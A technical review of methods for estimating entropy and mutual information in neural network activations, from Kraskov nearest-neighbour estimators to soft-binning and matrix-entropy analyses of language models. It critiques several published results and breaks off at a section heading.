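Suppose a single unit has four activations, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average of their logarithms is −1.78. Adding the other two terms, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 and ln 2 = 0.69, gives an estimate of 0.74 nats, or 1.07 bits. With k = 2, the distances are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the estimate is 0.39 nats, or 0.57 bits. Four points are too few for a reliable value. Doubling all four activations adds exactly 1 bit, as it should for a differential entropy.

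Moving the second activation from 0.2 to 0.101 lowers the k = 1 estimate from 0.74 to −1.46 nats. Each further tenfold reduction in the gap between the first two activations lowers the estimate by about 1.15 nats, and if they coincide the estimate is minus infinity.

### Neighbour counts for mutual information

Estimating h(X), h(T) and the joint entropy h(X,T) separately with the same k, then combining them as h(X) + h(T) − h(X,T), leaves errors that do not cancel. The error from assuming a constant density within a ball depends on the ball's size, and the balls are larger in the joint space because neighbours there must be close in both X and T.

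Kraskov and colleagues fix the distance instead. For each sample they find the k-th neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in X and in T. They then count the samples that are strictly closer than this in X alone, n_x, and in T alone, n_t. The logarithms of the distances cancel, and only counts remain:

Î(X;T) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)⟩,

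where the angle brackets stand for an average over the samples. If X and T are closely related, samples near each other in X are also near in T, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. A second version replaces the square around each sample with a rectangle that fits its neighbours more closely. Kraskov and colleagues prefer it in very high dimensions.

They recommend k between 2 and 4. A small k keeps the neighbourhoods small, so the density varies little inside them, but each distance fluctuates more from sample to sample. For a test of independence they suggest a much larger k, up to about N/2, because the systematic error was zero within the statistical error in all their simulations with independent variables. They had no proof of this, or of convergence in general. Weihao Gao, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath later proved that the estimate converges to the true value and bounded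 the rate of convergence, in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016).

Recoding either variable with an invertible function can change the estimate, although it leaves the true mutual information unchanged, so Kraskov and colleagues first rescale both variables to unit variance. In one of their tests, where most of the probability lay in narrow regions near the two axes, the estimator failed on the original values but was very accurate on their logarithms.

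### Zeros and repeated activations

ReLU networks produce duplicate activations. If several inputs give the zero vector, the distances between them are zero, and a single ln 0 term makes the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate minus infinity. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that used the same estimators, points out that this is the correct theoretical value. A distribution that puts positive probability on a single point has a differential entropy of minus infinity.

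When rounding creates ties in the data, Kraskov and colleagues add noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ and report good results for mutual information. This does not work for the entropy of a ReLU layer. Suppose a tenth of the inputs produce the zero vector in a layer of 10 units. Once noise is added, the distances among those activations are proportional to the size of the noise, so increasing it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ raises the estimated entropy by 0.1 × 10 × log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

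Gao, Kannan and colleagues, in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, adapted Kraskov and colleagues' method to variables that have a density in some places and repeated values in others. When a sample's k-th neighbour is at distance zero, their version replaces k with the number of samples that share its exact values, and otherwise it works much like the original. On purely discrete data it reduces to the plug-in estimate. In a test on mixed data, it was the only method whose error kept falling as the sample grew. In another test, where each variable had three numbers, adding noise gave a smaller error, but the result changed considerably when the noise scale went from 0.5 to 0.7.

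The correction for ties handles the zeros, but I(X;T) is still infinite for a continuous input and a deterministic layer. The convergence proof requires the joint probability of a small neighbourhood to be at most a fixed multiple of the product of the marginal probabilities, and a deterministic layer violates this condition.

### Activations on a thin surface

Even without duplicates, the true differential entropy is minus infinity when a layer's activations lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the layer has units. The estimator still returns a finite number because the sampled activations are some distance apart. On a surface of m dimensions, typical neighbour distances shrink in proportion to N^(−1/m), so by the formula for ĥ, each doubling of the sample changes the estimate by about 1 − d/m bits. With 10 units and a two-dimensional surface, the estimate falls by about 4 bits at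 each doubling.

A researcher can easily detect this failure by computing the estimate on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the estimate falls steadily as N grows, this indicates that the activations lie on a surface, and the slope gives a rough value for m. If the estimate levels off, the result is consistent with the activations having a density.

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations gives them a density. But assuming that this density is constant inside each ball is reasonable only if neighbours are closer together than the noise scale, which requires very many samples in a wide layer.

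Wide layers are a problem even when the activations fill the whole space evenly. Suppose 10,000 activations are uniform in a cube with sides of 1. A smaller cube that contains one activation on average has sides of 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.40 in 10 dimensions and 0.91 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as any other activation, and the estimator averages the density over a region almost as wide as the cube.

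### Strong dependence

The count-based estimate for mutual information has a ceiling near log N. Suppose T is an exact copy of a continuous X, so the true mutual information is infinite. For every sample, the same k − 1 others are closer than the k-th neighbour in both X and T. The formula then gives ψ(N) − ψ(k), whatever the distribution of X. With k = 3, this is 8.6 bits for 1,000 samples and 18.6 bits for a million.

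Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the true mutual information. For two variables and the rectangle version, an estimate within e nats of the true value I requires

N ≥ C exp(I − e) + 1,

where C is 1 for k = 1 and falls towards 1/e₀ for large k (with e₀ ≈ 2.718). To come within 0.1 nats of 20 bits, a researcher needs about a million samples, and for 30 bits about a billion. In their simulations the required numbers were even larger, but grew at the same exponential rate.

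The cause is again assuming that the density is constant. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let T be X plus a small uniform error. The samples lie in a thin diagonal strip, but the estimator spreads their probability over an upright rectangle that is mostly empty. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan correct this by fitting a tilted rectangle to the k neighbours and adding the average logarithm of the ratio of the upright area to the tilted area. If the tilted rectangle covers 1% of the upright one at every sample, the correction adds ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. With 5,000 samples and k = 5, the corrected estimate kept rising as they reduced the error, while the original levelled off.

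Tilted rectangles also come out smaller by chance when the density is constant, so the method applies the correction only when the ratio is below a threshold. In *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), the same researchers acknowledged that they had tuned this threshold by rule of thumb and could not guarantee the method's performance. They proposed a replacement that fits a Gaussian around each sample.

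In layers close to the input, X and T are extremely dependent, since T determines X almost exactly. A nearest-neighbour estimate of I(X;T) for such a layer mostly reflects N and k. Like binning, this method is more informative about noisy activations or labels with few values.

### Sample propagation in noisy networks

Goldfeld and colleagues study noisy networks in which each layer's activation is T = S + Z, where S is the layer's output before its own noise Z is added. The researcher doesn't know the distribution of S but knows that of Z exactly, including its scale β. Their sample-propagation estimator uses this knowledge, which a general-purpose method would ignore.

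To estimate h(T), they run n inputs through the network and record S for each one. They use these n values in place of the unknown distribution of S, which makes the distribution of T a mixture of n Gaussians with known centres and width β. To estimate h(T|X), they run a single input through the network many times. S varies between runs because of the noise in earlier layers, so the recorded values again define a mixture. They repeat this for every input and average the entropies of the mixtures. In the first hidden layer, the input determines S, so h(T|X) is just the entropy of the noise. The final estimate is h(T) − h(T|X).

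The second step is to compute the entropies of these mixtures. Goldfeld and colleagues draw random points from each mixture and average −ln p(t), where p is the mixture's known density. This average has no systematic error, and its random error is small compared with that of the first step. Kolchinsky and Tracey's pairwise bounds could also work here, but Goldfeld and colleagues found random sampling faster.

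For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1 before noise, they proved that the average absolute error is at most

(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n) nats,

for every input distribution, where c is a fixed constant. The error is therefore of order cᵈ/√n. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and once the term cᵈ dominates, each additional unit multiplies the required number by about c². A cleverer estimator can't avoid exponential growth, because Goldfeld and colleagues had shown in earlier work that any good estimator of such an entropy needs a number of samples exponential in d.

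For the small network with 4,096 inputs, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would require 4 × 10⁹ samples. This was infeasible because a single value of I(X;T) takes n + 1 entropy calculations, and a curve over training needs many such values. Goldfeld and colleagues started from the theoretical n at a few points on each curve, reduced it until the computation was manageable, and checked that the estimates stayed stable. They settled on 4 × 10⁶ samples and report that adding more did not change the results.

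With a thousand times fewer samples, the guaranteed bound on the error is about 32 times larger, or 25 nats. That is too large to be useful, because the input has only 8.3 nats of entropy. The case for the published curves therefore rests on the stability check. Relying on it is reasonable here, because the theorem covers the worst possible input distribution and ln(4 × 10⁶) is 15.2 nats, so the sample size isn't limiting the estimate.

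### Trained estimators

A neural network can also learn the density that the estimator needs. For any model q of the density of the noisy activations, the average of −ln q(t) over new activations is at least h(T + Z). Subtracting h(Z) gives an upper bound on I(X;T + Z), which exceeds the true value by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true density and q. Nash and colleagues suggested that such a model would work better than kernels for wide layers, but knew of no one who had tried it.

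Normalising flows are one family of suitable models. A flow applies a trainable invertible function f that turns the activations into approximately Gaussian noise, and obtains the density from

ln q(t) = ln g(f(t)) + ln|det J(t)|,

where g is the Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant accounts for the stretching of space, as log₂|det A| does for a linear map. A flow still needs added noise when the activations lie on a thin surface. Without it, the flow can concentrate its density on the surface without limit, and the estimated entropy keeps falling as training continues.

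The lower bound that Nash and colleagues followed during training instead uses a model q(x|t) of the input:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[ln q(X|T)].

They didn't know H(X) for natural images, so they reported only the second term. This is enough to compare layers on the same images, because H(X) shifts every layer's bound equally. By this measure, the largest drop was between the first and second convolutional layers. Yet the variety among images they generated from the activations increased most in later layers. They suggest that people may be poor judges of how much information an image contains.

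Other trained estimators learn only to recognise matching pairs. One gives a network the activation t for one of K inputs, and the network scores each input as a possible source. Write s(x,t) for the score, which is always positive. The average of

ln[s(x,t) / ((1/K) Σ s(xⱼ,t))],

with x the true source, is a lower bound on the mutual information. The true source is one of the K terms in the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the bound cannot exceed ln K. With 1,024 candidates it stops at 10 bits. Other versions, such as MINE, have no such cap built in, but they are still subject to the limit of McAllester and Stratos on guaranteed lower bounds.

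Estimates from a variational autoencoder can go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning*, Stricker, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 1, 2 and 6. They then trained an encoder to turn each hidden activation into a Gaussian code Z, and estimated I(X;Z) as the average divergence between p(z|x) and p(z). With ordinary training, the estimate was 22.5 bits for 10 hidden units and 518.8 bits for 200.

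MNIST contains 70,000 images, so a variable can carry at most 16.1 bits about which of them was the input. An average over those images can exceed this only if the p(z) in the calculation isn't the actual distribution of their codes. Variational autoencoders usually use a fixed Gaussian q(z) instead, and then

E[D(p(z|x)‖q(z))] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖q(z)).

The second term on the right is a mismatch that has nothing to do with the input. Stricker and colleagues also gave the divergence zero weight in training, so training didn't keep this mismatch small. Handwritten digits in general may well carry more than 16 bits, but these values don't show it.

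Another approach is to compress the activations, for instance with an autoencoder that reduces 1,000 units to 5 numbers, and then apply a nearest-neighbour estimator. This helps with wide layers and with activations that lie on thin surfaces. By the data processing inequality, compressing a noisy activation cannot add information about the input and may remove some, so even an exact estimate after compression may be too low. An autoencoder trained to reproduce the activations keeps their large variations but may discard small differences that the next layer uses. If the researcher adds the noise after compressing, the inequality no longer connects the result to I(X;T + Z), because the noise acts on the compressed numbers instead of the activations.

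### Tests with known answers

Since each method can fail without warning, a researcher should run it on data with a known answer before trusting it on a layer. The standard case is a pair of Gaussian variables with correlation r, for which

I = −½ ln(1 − r²) nats.

For r = 0.9 this formula gives 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. Kraskov and colleagues used it to measure how the error of their estimates depends on k and N. Accuracy on two numbers that share 1.2 bits is weak evidence that an estimator will be accurate on a 50-unit layer with 12 bits of mutual information, so the test should match the layer's width, sample size and likely mutual information. For example, 10 independent Gaussian pairs with r = 0.9 have a total mutual information of 12 bits.

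Gaussians are an unusually easy case because their density is smooth and has a single peak. *Beyond Normal*, a 2023 benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, creates harder cases by applying invertible functions to each of the variables in a distribution with known mutual information. This changes the shape of the data but not the mutual information. The tests include long-tailed distributions, many dimensions, high mutual information, and cases where only a few of the dimensions interact.

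Adding noise also lets a researcher test an entropy estimator on the layer being studied. If the input has finitely many values and the researcher adds Gaussian noise Z during the measurement, the density of T + Z is a known mixture of Gaussians centred on the noiseless activations. Random sampling from that mixture gives its entropy to any desired accuracy. The researcher can then give a nearest-neighbour or trained estimator 1,000 noisy activations, without the centres, and compare its estimate with the known value. The test data have the layer's actual geometry, including its clusters and thin surfaces.

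Published reference values can be wrong too. Kraskov and colleagues tried their method on points scattered around a ring, and the results disagreed seriously with earlier tables. In those tables, the mutual information between the two coordinates approached zero as the hole in the ring closed, which is impossible because each coordinate of a point in a disc still limits the other. Kraskov and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

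For photographs or the activations of a large network, the true value is usually unknown. Song and Ermon proposed in 2020 to check instead whether an estimator respects relations that true mutual information must satisfy. They found that existing trained estimators failed some of these checks. Applied to a layer, the checks are:

- **Independence.** After the researcher shuffles the activations among the inputs, the estimate should be zero.
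- **Data processing.** Adding a function of the noisy activation, such as a copy of some of its units, should leave the estimate unchanged. The copy must include the same noise, because a second reading with fresh noise really does provide more information.
- **Additivity.** If each sample consists of two independent inputs and their two activations, the estimate should be twice the value for one.

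The last check shows that the estimate cannot exceed log N. With 1,000 images and σ so small that every activation is distinct, the kernel estimate for single images is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. For 1,000 independent pairs of images it should be twice that, 19.93 bits, but it is still 9.97 bits because the pairs are also 1,000 distinct points.

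## Soft binning of language model activations

The activations of current language models contain thousands of numbers, too many for per-unit bins or nearest-neighbour estimators to work well. Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), proposed an alternative called soft entropy that takes little compute. It compares each activation with a small set of random directions and spreads it over them instead of assigning it to one bin. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) then used soft entropy to argue that language models learn by compressing their training data.

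### Why per-neuron bins fail

OLMo2 32B, one of the models studied, has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. If each unit were binned separately, nearly every distinct activation would fall in its own cell, and the plug-in estimate from 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each would be close to its ceiling of 22.3 bits.

Conklin and colleagues emphasise memory instead. The usual program stores a separate number for every bin of every unit. With 50 bins, one 512-token text would need 8.4 billion numbers. A program could use less memory by storing only the bin each value falls in, but there would still be too few samples.

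Clustering whole activations, as Voita and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but the researcher has to run the clustering algorithm separately for every layer and every training checkpoint. The researcher then has to process the texts a second time to assign activations to clusters, whereas soft entropy needs only one pass.

### The procedure

For a layer with d units, the steps are:

1. Draw m random directions w₁, …, w_m, each a vector of length 1, and keep them fixed.
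2. Divide each activation t by its length.
3. Compute its cosine with every direction, cᵢ = t·wᵢ/‖t‖.
4. Turn the cosines into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature ε: pᵢ(t) = exp(cᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/ε).
5. Average the weights over all tokens in all texts, which gives one distribution p̄ over the m directions.
6. Compute the entropy of p̄ and divide it by log m, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

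Conklin and colleagues use 100 directions and average the result over the layers. For the information about a label C, such as the current token, they repeat steps 5 and 6 using only the activations with that label:

Î(C;T) = H_soft(T) − Σ P(c) H_soft(T|C = c).

Suppose we pick one direction at random for each activation t, choosing direction i with probability pᵢ(t). Then Î(C;T) is exactly the mutual information within the sample between the label and the picked direction, divided by log m. H_soft includes the randomness of the pick, so it can be well above zero even for a layer that produces the same activation for every input.

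### A case with four directions

Take a layer of two units and, instead of random directions, let the four directions point right, up, left and down. With ε = 0.5, the results are:

| Activations | Average weights (right, up, left, down) | Entropy in bits | Divided by log₂ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) only | 0.78, 0.10, 0.01, 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
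| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The same four, each shifted by (3, 0) | 0.75, 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.57 |

For the activation (3, 0), the cosines are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and dividing them by 0.5 gives 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 0.14 and 1, and dividing these by their total, 9.52, gives the weights in the first row. This single activation has 1.05 bits of soft entropy, whereas hard bins would give 0. At ε = 0.1 its entropy would be almost zero, because nearly all the weight would go to the direction pointing right.

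If the two activations in the second row belong to different tokens, the estimated information about the token is 1.53 − 1.05 ≈ 0.47 bits (subtracted before rounding). The true value is 1 bit, because the activations distinguish the tokens perfectly.

### Choosing the temperature

The temperature determines how far apart two activations must be to count as different, like the bin width in ordinary binning. Conklin and colleagues calibrate the temperature so that they can compare models with activations of different sizes.

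They treat each activation as the centre of a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, with density proportional to exp(cosine/ε). The calibration sets this distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution equal to ln m, the largest divergence that m categories can show. The exact formula, given in *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018), contains Bessel functions. In many dimensions, however, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/d, and the divergence is close to 1/(2dε²). Setting this equal to ln m gives

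ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m).

For d = 4,096 and m = 100, 2d ln m is about 37,700, its square root is 194, and ε is about 0.005. Conklin and colleagues compute ε from tighter bounds on the exact formula, but the difference is negligible for activations this wide.

The binning is still soft at a temperature of 0.005 because cosines in 4,096 dimensions are small. Their standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest of 100 is typically about 0.04, so even the nearest direction is about 88° from the activation. Dividing the cosines by the temperature ε raises their standard deviation to about 3. The nearest direction then receives a little under half of the weight on average, and the entropy for a single activation is about 2.8 bits, or 0.4 after division by log₂ 100.

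Soft binning distinguishes nearby activations poorly. If two equally likely activations are 10° apart, the picked direction carries only about 0.04 bits of information about which activation it came from. At 1° apart, it carries about 0.0004 bits. The estimate therefore mainly reflects how activations spread over large angles. It can't exceed about 0.6 for any label, because the other 0.4 is the spread of a single activation.

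Conklin's thesis used ε = 0.01 for every model. At that temperature, the softmax inputs have a standard deviation of 8.8 for activations of 128 numbers and 1.4 for activations of 5,120, so a single activation puts most of its weight on one direction in the narrow model but spreads it over many in the wide one. Conklin found that the average layer entropy rose with size in the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, but some of that rise would occur even if the activations were arranged the same way. For a fairer comparison, Conklin also cut the activations into pieces of 32 numbers and averaged the entropies of the pieces. By this measure, entropy fell back in the largest models, and the 12-billion-parameter model's entropy was close to that of the smallest model.

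### Validation on Gaussians

Conklin tested the estimator on samples from 1,000 random Gaussian distributions in each of several dimensions between 16 and 256, using 10 to 100 directions. An exact formula gives the true differential entropy of a Gaussian. To compare the soft entropy with it, Conklin converted the soft entropy to a differential entropy by dividing each category's probability by a width inside the logarithm. Per-unit bins usually gave values that were too low, especially in higher dimensions, and k-means clusters gave values that were too high. Soft entropy gave values in between and was more accurate than the bins but slightly less accurate than the clusters, although it had the smallest error with only 100 samples.

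Conklin acknowledges that the conversion may add its own error and that mixtures of Gaussians would represent hidden activations better than single Gaussians do. Doubling every activation raises the differential entropy of a 256-dimensional Gaussian by 256 bits but leaves the soft entropy unchanged, because step 2 removes the length. Any agreement about scale must therefore come from the widths used in the conversion. The test also stops at 256 dimensions, far fewer than in the models of the 2026 paper. It supports using soft entropy as a rough measure of spread more than it supports the 2026 paper's claim that the estimator converges to the true entropy.

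### Early results on BERT and Pythia

The thesis applied soft entropy to training checkpoints of BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, and Pythia, which predicts the next token. In both, information about the current token rose early, and information about its neighbours then grew over a much longer period. The overall entropy of BERT's activations showed no lasting fall during 2 million training steps, but in Pythia models with 410 million parameters it fell significantly in the later part of training. Conklin suggests that the difference may come from the architecture or training task, or that BERT was not trained for long enough.

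Conklin also took 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed and compared their activations before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) with their accuracy afterwards. Overall entropy did not correlate significantly with accuracy on either of two tasks. On a task that requires comparing the meanings of two sentences, accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the share of information about neighbouring tokens. Accuracy in classifying sentiment had a correlation of 0.25 with the share about the current token. Each model contributed five fine-tuned versions with the same starting activations, so the effective sample is smaller than the 125 data points and the reported significance is too strong.

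### Expansion and compression during pre-training

Conklin and colleagues applied the calibrated version to OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers released many checkpoints from training. They used 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Their two main quantities are:

- **complexity**, the estimated information I(X;T) about the preceding text;
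- **expressivity**, the estimated information I(Y;T) about the text that follows.

Most long contexts occur only once, so short sequences replace the full context. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram, trigram and quadgram levels, X and Y each contain two, three or four tokens, respectively. These sequences are labels for the activation, which is always that of a single token.

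In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Later, around the point where the loss on next-token prediction began to level off, token-level complexity fell while expressivity stayed about the same. With trigrams and quadgrams, both fell. Conklin and colleagues identify these stages with the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in their small network. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. In the smallest model, both quantities also rose at first, but then they oscillated, and the ratio of expressivity to complexity slowly fell instead of approaching 1.

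They infer that a model may need a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Results from other model families suggest that training matters too. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. But the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on a small fraction as many tokens, compressed more clearly. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still expanding late in training. These models differ in both size and amount of training data, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

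They also divided the entropy into the parts explained by the current token, by one further token of context, and so on. For example, they subtracted the token information from the bigram information to find what the further token contributed. Short contexts explained most of the entropy. In the smallest model, the current token explained more of it, and context less, than in the other models. They suggest that the unexplained remainder probably reflects longer contexts, but part of it is the entropy that the softmax gives to each individual activation, which no label could explain.

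### Correlations with benchmark scores

To relate the estimates to performance, Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families on a combined score from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. They also estimated preference information by giving the models 10,000 examples from a data set called Tulu, in which a prompt has one answer that raters preferred and one that they rejected. The label in this case is whether the answer was preferred. The rank correlations with the combined score were:

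| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity (token level) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity (token level) | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

All the correlations except the one for expressivity were statistically significant. The ratio, called optimality, also predicted scores on the individual benchmarks except the one for instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with that benchmark.

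Larger models tend to score higher, so size could account for some of these correlations. Conklin and colleagues computed partial correlations that hold the number of parameters constant, which they print above their plots. However, their discussion relies on the uncontrolled values in the table, which are not enough to show that the estimates predict anything that size does not. For example, if size had a correlation of 0.6 with both the ratio and the benchmark score, controlling for it would reduce the correlation between the two from 0.52 to 0.25.

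Even a strong partial correlation would not rule out other explanations. Models from the same family share training data, tokenisers and architecture, so 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations. Newer models may also differ in both activations and scores because of better data.

The result for preference information is the strongest in the table. It also avoids some of the problems with the others, since there are only two labels, each with thousands of examples. But Conklin and colleagues point out that Tulu's preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct, so a model that recognises correct answers would probably do well on both measures. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, is another possible common cause. It consistently raised preference information in the Llama models and in Gemma 3,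 though not in earlier Gemma models.

### Vector length and a common offset

Step 2 removes the length of each activation, so (1, 0) and (100, 0) count as identical. Conklin and colleagues defend this because cosines are standard in language research and some studies find that a vector's length mainly encodes word frequency. But a token's frequency is information about the token, so discarding it can lower the estimate of I(X;T). Many transformers rescale activations before each block, which makes length less important to the next computation. Length still affects the result, because the block's output is added to the unscaled activation, and the same output changes a short vector's direction more than a long one's.

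Conklin tried a version that used straight-line distances, which would keep the length. It was about four times slower and used much more memory, and the researcher would first have to find the range of the activations to place the reference points.

Removing the length also makes the estimate sensitive to a vector that all activations share. In the last row of the four-direction table, adding (3, 0) to every activation reduced the entropy from 2 bits to 1.13, because the shifted activations point in nearly the same direction from the origin. They are still distinct, and a linear layer could undo the shift by adjusting its bias. Soft entropy can therefore fall during training because the shared vector grows, even if the differences between activations stay the same. Subtracting the average activation before step 2 would show how much of the fall this explains.

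### The straight-line bound

Conklin and colleagues describe models as optimally compressed when they lie near the line I(X;T) = I(Y;T), where the ratio in the table is 1. This description depends on whether the line is the right limit. In a companion post, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin claims that they are the first to show quantitatively that pre-training is lossy compression.

When the activation depends on the following text only through X, the data processing inequality gives I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T). The paper acknowledges that this limit is generally looser than the true information bottleneck bound. If X determines Y, the two coincide until I(X;T) reaches the entropy of Y, but the current token rarely determines the next one. A model on the line I(Y;T) = I(X;T) is still optimal, because the true bound can't lie above that line. But a model below the line may already be at the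 true bound, so the smallest OLMo2 model could move away from the line without becoming less efficient.

Using short sequences causes a more serious problem. The inequality holds when X is the whole preceding text, but it can fail when X is only the current token, because the activation also depends on earlier tokens that help predict the next one. Suppose a sequence repeats the results of two fair coin flips, a and b, in the order a, b, a, b and so on. If a layer stores only the previous token, its activation is independent of the current token but determines the next one. Then I(X;T) = 0 and I(Y;T) = 1 bit, which violates the inequality. Some of the quadgram estimates do exceed the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. At the token level, a ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't establish that a model keeps only relevant information.

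They computed the true bound numerically for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, but the method failed to converge for larger ones. At 50,000 tokens, the bound levelled off at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the highest token complexity of any open model was 0.15. They conclude that the models are far below saturation, the point at which a straight line would stop being a suitable approximation. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the softmax limits the estimated complexity to about 0.6 even for a layer that identifies every token.

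### Labels that occur only once

Suppose a layer ignores the current token, so that its activations vary with context but have the same distribution for every token. The true value of I(X;T) is then zero. For a token x that occurs once, with activation t, the conditional distribution in the formula for Î is just p(t), the weights of that single activation. If every token occurs once, the estimate becomes

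Î(X;T) = H_soft(T) − (average entropy of p(t) over the sample).

Entropy is concave, so the entropy of the average weights is at least the average of the individual entropies, and the estimate is positive unless every activation has the same weights. If each activation in the third row of the four-direction table happened to occur with a different token, the estimate would be 2 − 1.05 = 0.95 bits, or 0.47 after normalisation, even though the layer's activations don't depend on token identity. If each token had appeared equally often with all four activations, the estimate would be zero.

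This is the soft version of the upward bias with few samples per label. It matters most for longer sequences, because common tokens make up most of a text, but many trigrams and most quadgrams are rare. If every sequence occurs once, the formula gives the same value for I(Y;T) and I(X;T) for any model, so their ratio is 1. Sparse labels therefore move a model's estimates closer to the line. Conklin and colleagues found that models lie closer to the line with longer sequences and interpreted this as better compression of contextual information, but this bias could explain at least part of the result.

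The paper treats the token, bigram and trigram estimates as reliable because they began to converge by 5,000 samples, and it warns that the quadgram estimates are noisy. Convergence is weaker evidence of reliability for text than for many other kinds of data, because new rare sequences keep appearing as the sample grows. Shuffling the labels would measure the bias directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

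### The authors' robustness tests

Conklin and colleagues claim only to estimate entropy for a particular sample of data, not for the model's activations in general. They argue that holding the data constant still allows comparisons between models. This works best for checkpoints of one model, because their labels are identical. Different model families divide the same texts into different tokens, so their estimates can have different biases. The bias can also change between checkpoints, because the formula for labels that occur once depends on how widely the activations spread. If the activations expanded overall and then contracted, the estimated information would rise and fall even in a layer that ignores tokens.

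They repeated the analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other data sets, Tulu and the exam questions of MMLU. The two phases appeared each time, although the values changed. The phases also appeared when they replaced the average weighted by token frequency with one that counts every distinct token equally. But the equal-weight average is more susceptible to the bias, because a token seen once has as much weight as the most common token.

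None of the reported tests varies the temperature. Changing the number of directions, m, is not a substitute, since the calibration formula raises ε by only about 8% when m falls from 100 to 50. Whether a binned estimate rises or falls can depend on the bin width, so a test at half and double the temperature would be useful. The temperature in the thesis was chosen after trials on reference distributions, which don't show whether the phases in OLMo2 depend on it.

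No independent replication of the results on language models appears to have been published. The software package *NAM_Entropy* makes the estimator easy to use, and *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) applied it to networks that solve optimisation problems, but neither tests those results.

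## Matrix entropy and learned binary codes in language models

Researchers who study language models also use two alternatives to soft binning. Matrix entropy measures how evenly a set of activations spreads over its own principal directions, and needs no bins or reference directions. A binary autoencoder learns to encode each activation as a string of zeros and ones, and researchers calculate a number of bits from these strings. Both measures are finite and can differ between layers even when no two prompts share an activation. But neither estimates H(T), and both depend on choices that can greatly change the result.

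### Calculating matrix entropy

Take N activations t₁, …, t_N, either from the tokens of one prompt or from different prompts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every pair, Kᵢⱼ = tᵢ·tⱼ, which gives an N × N matrix K.
2. Divide K by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal contains the squared lengths of the activations, so the trace is their total squared length.
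3. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, which are never negative and add up to 1, and compute S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ nats.

Each eigenvalue is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. If the average activation is zero, this is also the direction's share of the variance. S is zero when all activations lie on one line through the origin. It is largest when the activations spread evenly over as many directions as possible, and it then equals the logarithm of N or of the number of units, whichever is smaller. For example, S for two vectors of length 1 is 0.69 nats when they are at right angles, 0.56 nats at 60° and zero when parallel.

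The exponential of S is roughly the number of directions in use. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli's effective rank (2007) is similar but uses the singular values of the activation matrix, whose squares are the eigenvalues of K. Squaring makes the values' shares of their total less even, so exp(S) is never larger than the effective rank. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which give an effective rank of 1.89. Their squares have shares of 4/5 and 1/5, which give an exp(S) of 1.65. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states the inequality backwards. Its proof scales both the singular values and the eigenvalues to sum to 1 but still treats the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values, which is possible only if there is one nonzero value.

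### Matrix entropy and Shannon entropy

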